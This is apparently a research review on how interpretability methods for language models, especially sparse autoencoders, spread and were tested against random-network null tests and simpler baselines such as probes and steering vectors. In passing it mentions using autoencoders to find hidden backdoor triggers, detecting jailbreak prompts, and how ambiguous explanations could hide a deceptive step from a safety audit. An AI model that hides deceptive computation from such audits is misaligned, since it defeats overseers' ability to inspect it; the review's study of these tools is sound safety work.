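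A sixth of the staff is a large share for one method, though far from a majority. These figures are for 2025, when some researchers had already switched to other work, so they can't show how concentrated the field was at its peak.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 620 people in technical AI safety. About a fifth of them, 122 people, work at the ten organisations it lists as focused mainly on interpretability. Anthropic has 40 of the 122, the company Goodfire 29, the research lab Transluce 15 and David Bau's university group 12.

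Six of the ten organisations started in 2024, and they employ 57 of the 122 people, so many of the field's jobs were new when negative results on sparse autoencoders came out in March 2025. A young interpretability organisation can switch methods, but it is unlikely to leave interpretability because one method gives poor results.

The count has obvious errors. Its author put each organisation in a single category, which leaves out DeepMind's interpretability team, and entered Apart Research twice. A commenter who works on AI safety at a university objected that the method misses academics who do safety research outside safety organisations, and the author agreed.

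### A community with its own channels

NLP researchers began studying the internals of language models around 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL, the field's main conference, added a track for the subject in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how a second community formed alongside them.

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image classifiers that really did differ from the dominant method there, the saliency map. In 2021 Olah and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where others were already pursuing largely the same goals with largely the same methods. Most of the newcomers who followed them came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many came because they thought advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival.

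Until mid-2023 this group shared most of its work on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and talked on Slack and Discord, including in a Discord reading group. It also met at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many researchers in the older community didn't know the newer one existed, and newcomers could mistake the older researchers' silence on the forums for a lack of interest. The reading lists in popular beginner guides went back only to 2021 or 2022.

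A beginner who started there would have missed what NLP researchers learned about baselines in 2018 and 2019, when they found that many probing experiments seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with control tasks and simpler probes. Researchers had also been publishing on sparse representations of language since at least 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several colleagues who complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools.

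That older work was fairly well known. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared interpretability and analysis papers with other kinds, using a citation graph of 185,384 papers built around two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of being cited more than a random paper on machine translation, and most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield.

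The number of such papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout. Over the same years, papers at ACL alone rose from 1,263 to 3,113, by Khanbayov and Kurban's count. The two studies count papers differently, but the comparison suggests that the older interpretability community was growing about as fast as its conferences, or more slowly, shortly before the mechanistic label became popular.

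Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Nearly all thought interpretability was important, but those who worked on it rated its contribution to recent progress lower than the others did. Respondents said the field lacked standardised, robust methods, among other things. The team recruited partly through its own networks, so the sample probably leans towards people who like the subject, which makes the complaint about methods more significant.

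Separation between the research communities can explain only part of why sparse autoencoders were tested late. The leading researchers on the method already knew about linear probes, and the older community had itself let probing spread before working out proper controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from that older community, and some of their evidence is irritated social media posts. Still, their account fits the documents. The history of probing gave researchers a reason to ask for random controls and strong baselines in 2023, but a newcomer who knew only the forums would not have known that history.

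### Students, grants and a popular label

The label "mechanistic" became valuable in itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why researchers in the older community began to apply it to their own work: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Respondents interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, testing models from the outside, and research on governance.

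MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme that began in 2021, was one important route into interpretability, including for many people from outside machine learning. It places newcomers with established researchers, which teaches skills well and also spreads the mentors' preferred methods quickly.

The evidence on money is thinner. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They name Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. For sparse coding, Arb Research describes the funders as "everyone, roughly", including the leading AI companies, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. (Coefficient Giving also paid for the review.)

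Neither source breaks down the grants by method or records what applicants had to show. Those requirements affect how soon a method is tested more than the total funding does. If a funder asks for a comparison with a probe before renewing a grant, the test happens sooner, but a funder who asks only for a promising direction may pay for another year of work without it. A list of funders doesn't show which of these they required. Companies make such decisions internally, and the staff figures show only that Anthropic and others were willing to pay for interpretability in general.

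### Ready-made dictionaries

Follow-up work came quickly after Anthropic's October 2023 paper on dictionaries for a small language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven examples from 2024, including two from DeepMind on better ways to train the dictionaries. Several groups also released their dictionaries for free. DeepMind released Gemma Scope, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released autoencoders for every layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B.

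Training a large dictionary requires running a language model over a huge amount of text, and these releases let researchers skip that step. A student interested in how a model represents the past tense, for example, can download a free dictionary, find the latents that respond to past-tense sentences, change their values and see how the output changes. SAELens, a software library, loads the dictionary, and Neuronpedia, a website, shows the texts that activate each latent. The next student can reuse nearly all of this for another concept.

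Lamsiyah and colleagues put studies that adopt an existing dictionary in a separate category, and find many of them among studies that alter a model's behaviour or build a new system. This fits the idea that free dictionaries led to many more papers, but does not prove it, since a promising method would also attract people who want to apply it.

Better evidence that convenience matters comes from outside the safety community. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods with popular, well-documented software. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that did not use large language models, Calderon and Reichart found LIME or SHAP in only 6.3% of those from NLP, but in 17.5% of those from other fields, such as medicine and the social sciences. They attribute much of this gap to the software, and think that many researchers outside NLP choose these methods because they are familiar rather than suitable.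 This is a plausible inference, but they did not ask those researchers for their reasons.

Free dictionaries make testing easier too, but a fair comparison also needs labelled examples and a carefully tuned probe, which dictionaries don't provide. The tools therefore reduced the work needed for another application more than the work needed for a good test.

### Promise or fashion

Because the growth of AI research explains so little of the rise, the main remaining explanations are that researchers saw real promise in the method or that they followed one another. Either would produce a steep curve. Following others may sometimes be sensible, because a beginner can reasonably treat experts' interest as evidence that a method is promising.

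Khanbayov and Kurban advise researchers who are choosing a direction to pick topics that are less than three years old, have recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, appear at several conferences and have clear founding papers. None of these conditions concerns whether the methods work, so the advice illustrates how fashion could shape research. The rule is also an unreliable guide to popularity, because when Khanbayov and Kurban applied similar criteria to 2022 data, only 27% of the flagged topics went on to triple.

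Paper counts could help show whether researchers took up sparse autoencoders for their promise or because they were fashionable. If researchers expected the method to beat simpler tools, fewer new papers should have appeared after March 2025, especially on tasks where probes had won. If they chose it because it was prominent and convenient, bad results should have mattered less. Testing this would require monthly counts of new papers on sparse autoencoders and on probes, dated by first posting, and a record of whether each paper included a strong baseline. This is feasible, since *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs better foundations, used a language model to record whether papers at the NeurIPS conference claimed a new method, a study with human users or a concrete practical benefit.

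Comparing paper counts across models would also help test whether convenience was the main driver. If it was, papers should have clustered on models with free dictionaries soon after each release, even where other models suited the question better.

The available counts show no collapse. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues includes 53 studies from 2025 and 66 from the first nine and a half months of 2026. Publication delays inflate the later figure. For example, the survey dates CRISP, a method for making models forget things, to 2026, but Arb Research listed it among 2025's outputs. But at least twelve of the sparse autoencoder papers the survey cites first appeared online between February and September 2026, long after the negative results.

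The topics of these papers have changed. Studies mainly about dictionary design fell from 12 in 2025 to 10 in 2026, while studies of speech, images and other media rose from 1 to 11. The total excluding media studies rose only slightly, from 52 to 55. The five papers from August and September 2026 mostly apply the method to particular problems, such as finding hidden triggers in a model or making it refuse harmful requests.

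This could be a healthy response to the evidence, and it roughly matches what DeepMind's team had recommended. It could also be a fashion reaching neighbouring fields late, as LIME and SHAP did. The totals can't show which explanation is right, partly because they include critical papers. Arb Research's 44 outputs on sparse coding include papers showing that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features and that a related method gives more interpretable results. The most helpful figures would be how many of the new applications compared their results with a probe or a steering vector, and in how many of those the autoencoder still performed better.

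## Tests on random networks and random features

Only experiments can show whether sparse autoencoders found anything, since paper counts just measure how many people took up the method. The experiments that take the fewest resources are null tests, which check whether a method reports a finding where there is nothing to find.

The statistics are simple. Suppose a method scores 0.80 on a trained network. Researchers make B copies of the network with random weights, run the method on each, and compute

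p = (1 + number of copies that score at least 0.80) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies reaches 0.80, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which meets the usual 5% standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, recommends this test for interpretability methods in general.

Choosing what to randomise is harder. Randomising the weights removes everything the network learned but keeps its architecture and input. Shuffling the labels leaves the network unchanged and shows what a classifier can fit by itself. Researchers can also keep a language model's trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer) and randomise the rest to isolate what the later layers add.

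### Saliency maps

By 2018 researchers had many kinds of saliency map, and often judged them by how sensible they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output back to the input. A classifier with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains why the trained classifier labelled an image "junco" should change when the weights are randomised.

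The simplest maps, which show how much the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, did change, and so did those from GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while it traces the score back to the pixels, produced almost the same picture from a fully random network. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no trained model.

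With integrated gradients, another popular method, the bird stayed visible after several blocks had become random, although the signs of the values in the explanation were scrambled by then. This method roughly multiplies each pixel's sensitivity by its value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are, and the digit shows up even if the sensitivities are pure noise.

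This test dates from October 2018, nearly four years after guided backpropagation appeared in December 2014. Mahendran and Vedaldi had given a partial warning in 2016, when they showed that some methods of this family barely distinguish between the neurons they are meant to explain.

Later work made the verdict less clear. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how one randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they also depend on the images. When a picture has one object, a correct map for a trained network may roughly outline that object, and so may the map for a random network. The researchers therefore made pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the right object in the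 trained network's maps, which looked different from the random network's maps.

Other researchers extended the test to new settings, as in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), or ran it as a routine check on a new design, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Probes

Probes can also fail because a flexible classifier may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict parts of speech from a set of 45 tags. As a control, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Knowledge of grammar does not help with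 this task, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They called the gap between real and control accuracy "selectivity".

A linear probe and a small neural network scored almost the same on the real task, 97.2% and 97.3%, but on the control task the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between real and control accuracy, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its control accuracy to 80.6% and barely affected its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

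The earliest probing papers that Hewitt and Liang cite are from 2016. Random representations appeared as a baseline in 2018 and control tasks in September 2019, so these checks came two to three years later.

Probing researchers responded by limiting the size of their probes. Some also began testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned whether accuracy on a control task reflects only the probe. Its new kind of probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's figures show that control accuracy also depends on the activations, since the same linear probe scored about 71% with ELMo's first layer and about 65% with its second.

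Researchers still use control tasks. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to activations from a model's written reasoning. Success in that study depends partly on an activation's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control.

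### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers ran the first null tests of sparse autoencoders early, and the method passed them. The forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reported that learned features were easier to explain than random directions, even when the random directions had a similar activation threshold. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a dictionary on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. Many of the dictionary's latents responded to a single word fragment, such as "span" or "file", but the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

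Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on much larger models, using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and in a third they used Pythia before any training. As a control, they gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, which left no consistent pattern to find.

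For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe what activated each one. They then marked words in new examples, some correctly and some not, and tested whether the language model could tell which markings were right using only the description. On the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, which fits the earlier result on a one-layer model.

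The latents themselves did differ. In the later layers of a trained network, they responded to a wider range of words, whereas in a random network they mostly responded to only one word or a few at every depth. A description such as "responds to the word 'span'" is easy to check, so a dictionary full of such latents scores well.

Heap and colleagues originally called their paper "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". They changed the title for the ICLR 2026 version to fault the metrics, which is closer to what the experiment supports.

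### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Besides the baseline with fixed random directions, they trained one whose directions could change only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 or above to their starting values. A third baseline fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent.

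The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. When a classifier had to detect a concept from a single latent, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoder 0.72. Causal editing means changing one fact and leaving others alone, for example moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. On this test, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder 0.72.

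These comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each measure. The full results for one design, at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, are less even:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
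| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The baselines came close to the trained autoencoder, but none matched it throughout. Across two designs and three model layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The baseline that did best at editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any direction that training favours. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 can reflect a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a component of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

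The probing result is harder to dismiss. A dictionary of entirely random directions scored 0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With more than 70,000 latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test selects the best one.

In their synthetic experiment, only TopK, OpenAI's design with a fixed number of active latents, recovered more than a small fraction of the true features. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three designs 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones, although all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Earlier synthetic tests had typically used dictionaries about twice as large as the activation, compared with 32 times here, which may be why sparse autoencoders did well in them.

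On real activations, TopK with random parts again scored close to fully trained TopK, and Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the synthetic data. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because if the usual scores can't show whether a dictionary is right, they can't be used to reject TopK's. The synthetic features were also independent of one another, unlike those of a real network, as the researchers acknowledge.

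### A random BERT and four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* begins with a test on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for anything related to whether the review was positive. They first correlated the main directions of variation at each layer with the sentiment, and several correlations passed the 5% significance threshold. Chance explains this, since about ten in every 200 such correlations will pass by luck. A standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove them.

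A probe trained on a random network's activations predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. The correction doesn't help here. A random network probably still preserves some information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "awful" predicts a bad review.

A better comparison is with other random networks. In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin on sentiment, but none differed significantly from 100 random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its lead over the random copies grew in the later layers and a larger sample might have confirmed the difference.

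*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure. Estimation error covers chance correlations and results that change from one training run to the next. Misspecification means no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, for instance when researchers look for a single direction but the concept has a more complicated shape. A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when someone takes a probe's success as proof that the network computes sentiment. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The random BERT case combines estimation error with a mismatched claim. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null tests can catch much of the mismatch, but neither solves non-identifiability.

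### Two explanations that fit equally well

Suppose a network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Researchers often test an explanation by switching off everything it leaves out and checking that the output stays the same. Here, the output still equals X if they keep only A or only B. The explanation that A produces the output and the explanation that B produces it both pass, and researchers can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one because they are equally simple.

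Another experiment can show that a correct explanation must include both units. With X set to 0 and A forced to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that mentions only A. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which units to force.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one explanation.

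Real models may be less ambiguous. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, and language models do many things at once. Méloux and colleagues also point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour well enough. But uniqueness would matter in a safety audit if one of two equally good explanations included a deceptive step and the other didn't.

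Sparse dictionaries have the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues note that, in classical theory, activations determine a unique dictionary only under fairly strong conditions, so they expected that a dictionary could reconstruct activations well with the wrong features.

### What a failed null test shows

One reply to these results is that a random network does contain something to find. Text is sparse, in that any given word is absent from most sentences, and random layers can preserve this. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions fᵢ with strengths aᵢ. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

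Wx = Σ aᵢ(W fᵢ)

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active at the same strengths. So an autoencoder that finds a latent for "serendipitous" in a random network may be describing that network correctly. Heap and colleagues built small models in which random layers preserved this structure or appeared to increase it, though they did not establish which effect explains their main result.

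Work on chess models gives this reply some support. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so random layers are less likely to represent it directly. But a latent that only reflects which words are in the text is little evidence of what the model learned.

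Another reply is that these tests count more directly against the metrics than against the method. Heap and colleagues say this about their own results, as do Korznikov and colleagues, and they are right. Still, researchers had used reconstruction and interpretability scores both to choose between designs and to argue that the method worked, so the tests weakened much of the published support for sparse autoencoders, even though nobody had shown that the dictionaries were wrong.

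### Why the tests came when they did

| Method | First influential claim | Null test | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | December 2014 | October 2018 | nearly 4 years | failed, but passed a modified test in 2021 |
| Probes | 2016 | 2018 and September 2019 | 2 to 3 years | linear probes more selective than flexible ones |
| Sparse autoencoders, one-layer model | October 2023 | October 2023 | none | passed |
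| Sparse autoencoders, larger language models | October 2023 | January 2025 | about 16 months | usual scores often failed to separate trained from random |
| Sparse autoencoders with random parts | October 2023 | February 2026 | 28 months | scores came close to full training |

Compute requirements don't explain the delays. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on one GPU, and some null tests need at most one run of the network. The leading researchers also knew of the idea, since Anthropic's team had run a null test in its first major paper on the method.

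A more likely reason is that sparse autoencoders passed the early tests. Heap and colleagues mention two earlier studies of the method on random networks, the one-layer test and the chess study, and both favoured it. A researcher who knew of them could reasonably have thought the matter settled. But the one-layer test used a tiny model, the chess study used data unlike language, and neither result held for large language models.

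Researchers also changed how they judged latents. Anthropic's team looked at the latents from its random model and noticed that most of the legible ones responded to single words, which an average score from an automatic pipeline does not show. The score that Heap and colleagues used dates from October 2024, only three months before their test, so the delay for that metric was short.

The delay in testing frozen dictionaries is harder to excuse. Fixing the decoder at random values requires a small change to the training code, and researchers could already score latents automatically in 2023. Anyone training a sparse autoencoder that autumn could have run a basic version of the test.

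## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

Null tests can discredit a score, but they don't show whether a method is useful. A dictionary with many wrong entries might still help someone catch a dangerous request or change how a model behaves. To find out, researchers have to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on the same tasks. They began doing this on a large scale in early 2025.

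### The comparisons of 2024

In an earlier, smaller comparison from May 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, using a task in which the model must identify which of two people named in a sentence receives an object. They also built a dictionary for this task using labels. The autoencoders found interpretable latents, but the labelled dictionary gave better control over the model's answers.

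Kantamneni and colleagues looked for other evidence from 2024 and found little for or against the usefulness of latents. One group had used latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Another had used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming), and the latents beat the baselines when labelled examples were scarce. Each study examined one case in detail, and their baselines varied in rigour. By contrast, a third study found latents worse than ordinary neurons at separating different facts about places, and a fourth found them less effective than existing methods at making a model forget knowledge about biological weapons.

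Anthropic also ran a comparison in 2024, training classifiers on latents for a biology-related task. The results were encouraging, especially when the classifiers used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text.

The delay before a method is tested therefore depends on how demanding the test has to be. A narrow comparison with a method that uses labelled data appeared about seven months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, while comparisons across many concepts took almost sixteen. Until then, enthusiasts and sceptics could each cite a few studies, but neither had enough evidence to persuade the other.

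### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied harmful requests using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for the final test. The data included jailbreaks as well as harmless prompts that quoted a harmful request but asked only for a trivial operation on its words, so alarming vocabulary was a poor guide to whether a prompt was harmful.

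The gap between the latents and the linear probe depended on how many latents a classifier used. A classifier with a single latent could not even fit its training prompts. One with about 20 fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kinds, but did distinctly worse on the final test.

The team then checked whether its comparison was unfair to the autoencoders. It had trained the public ones on ordinary text and not on the model's replies in conversations, so it trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, which let the probe use information from every latent instead of only 20. This probe was still significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the true activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some information about harmfulness.

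The study gave the probe one advantage. The autoencoder latents had revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and the team removed these differences before the comparison. A linear probe trained on the original data might have learned them and done worse. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, but think they could have found the problem without autoencoders given more time.

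The study also covers only one concept, harmful intent. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case a probe could succeed by combining many concepts that the autoencoder correctly separated. Testing for this requires studying many concepts.

### A quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline was on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and built classifiers from the activation at the last token (word or word fragment), then repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

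Each autoencoder probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines applied five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks, to the raw activations. Every classifier was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

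With so many datasets and settings, some autoencoder probe will beat the baselines by luck. The researchers therefore asked what a practitioner would gain by adding autoencoder probes to an existing toolkit. They call the toolkit a "quiver" and each method an "arrow". For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this with and without the autoencoder probes in the quiver:

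gain = AUC of the method picked from baselines and autoencoder probes − AUC of the method picked from baselines alone

Suppose logistic regression is the best baseline and scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. The practitioner picks the probe and loses 0.02 on test data. If the probe had scored only 0.89 on validation data, the practitioner would have kept logistic regression and the gain would have been zero. This design favours specialised tools, because a tool that is useless on most datasets can still raise the average if validation scores identify the datasets where it works.

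With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected readable latents to help most when data were poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples and, separately, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. Under these conditions, the practitioner picked autoencoder probes for up to 40 datasets but still gained nothing on average.

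The quiver doesn't work when the validation data are misleading, so the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression in two other conditions. In one, they flipped up to half of the training labels. In the other, they changed the kind of text between training and testing, for instance by switching languages. Logistic regression did better on average in both.

Being able to read the latents helped a little. One probe was used to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in another language. A language model read descriptions of the probe's eight latents and ranked one about living rooms first and one about materials for scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on the text in the other language by 0.024. The same procedure raised the AUC by 0.052 on a task about question answering.

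These results are broader than DeepMind's, but the two studies are not independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both studies tested Gemma Scope autoencoders, so a flaw in those autoencoders would affect both. However, the replication on Llama used autoencoders from another group.

### An advantage that disappeared

Anthropic's classifier study had suggested that autoencoders could do better by taking each latent's highest value across all tokens. A probe on the last token can miss a concept that appears early in a text. If a long post mentions basketball in its second sentence and ends with a complaint about parking, the last activation may hold little trace of basketball, but the highest value of a basketball latent would still reflect the early mention.

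When Kantamneni and colleagues let autoencoder probes combine information from all tokens, the share of cases in which these probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers let a baseline use all tokens too, the autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Nearly two thirds of the apparent improvement had come from using the whole text, which doesn't require sparse dictionaries.

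The 19.6% was a correct measurement, and a paper could have reported it as an advance without stating anything false. But it would have been a mistake to compare the new method after two changes with the old method after none. Researchers who work on autoencoders can easily make this mistake because they naturally spend weeks improving them and may spend an afternoon on the baseline.

### Steering

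Steering is a different job, and a different group tested it. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released AxBench, a benchmark in which a method must make a model work a given concept, such as baseball, into its replies to unrelated instructions. A language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

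score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three reduces it to 0. A method therefore gets no credit for an incoherent reply, even if every sentence mentions baseball.

In steering tests on Gemma 2 models, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, scored about 0.6, steering vectors about 0.24, and sparse autoencoders about 0.17. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoders' latents made them much better at detecting concepts but no better at steering.

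Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but it is unsuitable for some safety work. For example, writing "this is not a test" in the prompt is unlikely to stop a model from suspecting a test. The comparison with steering vectors is more informative for such work. The autoencoders lost to steering vectors by a smaller margin than to prompting, but both methods did badly.

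### SAEBench's eight measures

Researchers who wanted to improve autoencoders needed a better target than reconstruction error. Adam Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, first in December 2024 and then as a paper in March 2025, with more than 200 autoencoders to test it on. Two of its eight measures are older proxy metrics: loss recovered, and how well a language model can describe what activates each latent. Two more concern whether single latents match concepts. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can detect a known concept. Feature absorption looks for latents that unexpectedly fail to activate on some examples of their concept, such as a latent for words beginning with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a more specific latent activates instead.

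The other four involve changing the model's activations. One is a causal editing test like the one Korznikov and colleagues later used. Another removes an accidental correlation from a classifier. A third checks whether disabling the latents for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts intact. The last tests whether a model can forget dangerous knowledge without losing other knowledge.

In SAEBench, autoencoders with better proxy scores did not reliably do better on the practical measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, scored slightly worse on the proxies but were much better at separating concepts. A team choosing designs by reconstruction error, as most did in 2024, would have rejected them. But SAEBench mainly compares autoencoders with one another, so a high rank doesn't show that an autoencoder would outperform a probe.

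### Replies from the method's defenders

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench underrated autoencoders because it used poor labels. These came from Neuronpedia, where a language model generates a description of each latent from texts that activate it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag, discarded rare tags and latents with little estimated influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

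On several of the sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though prompting was still better. As a check, the researchers steered with 100 random latents, using their Neuronpedia labels, and got scores close to those AxBench reported for latents. AxBench's result therefore holds for typical latents with typical labels, and the improvement comes from choosing and labelling latents better.

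This is a real correction, but the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels, perhaps because the tags were simpler. LoRA might have improved too, but the researchers used its old score instead of running it on the new tags. They also kept only the best-matched latents, whereas AxBench scored its methods on a fixed list of concepts. The study most needs a baseline that uses steering vectors made directly from the tagged posts, since anyone with those posts can make one without a dictionary.

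Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to a model and don't recommend it for products. They consider it useful for research because if activating a latent makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is probably right.

Kenny Peng and colleagues gave a more fundamental reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), arguing that these benchmarks tested autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. Researchers who already have labelled examples of a concept can train a probe on them directly, so an autoencoder is more useful when they don't yet know which concepts to label.

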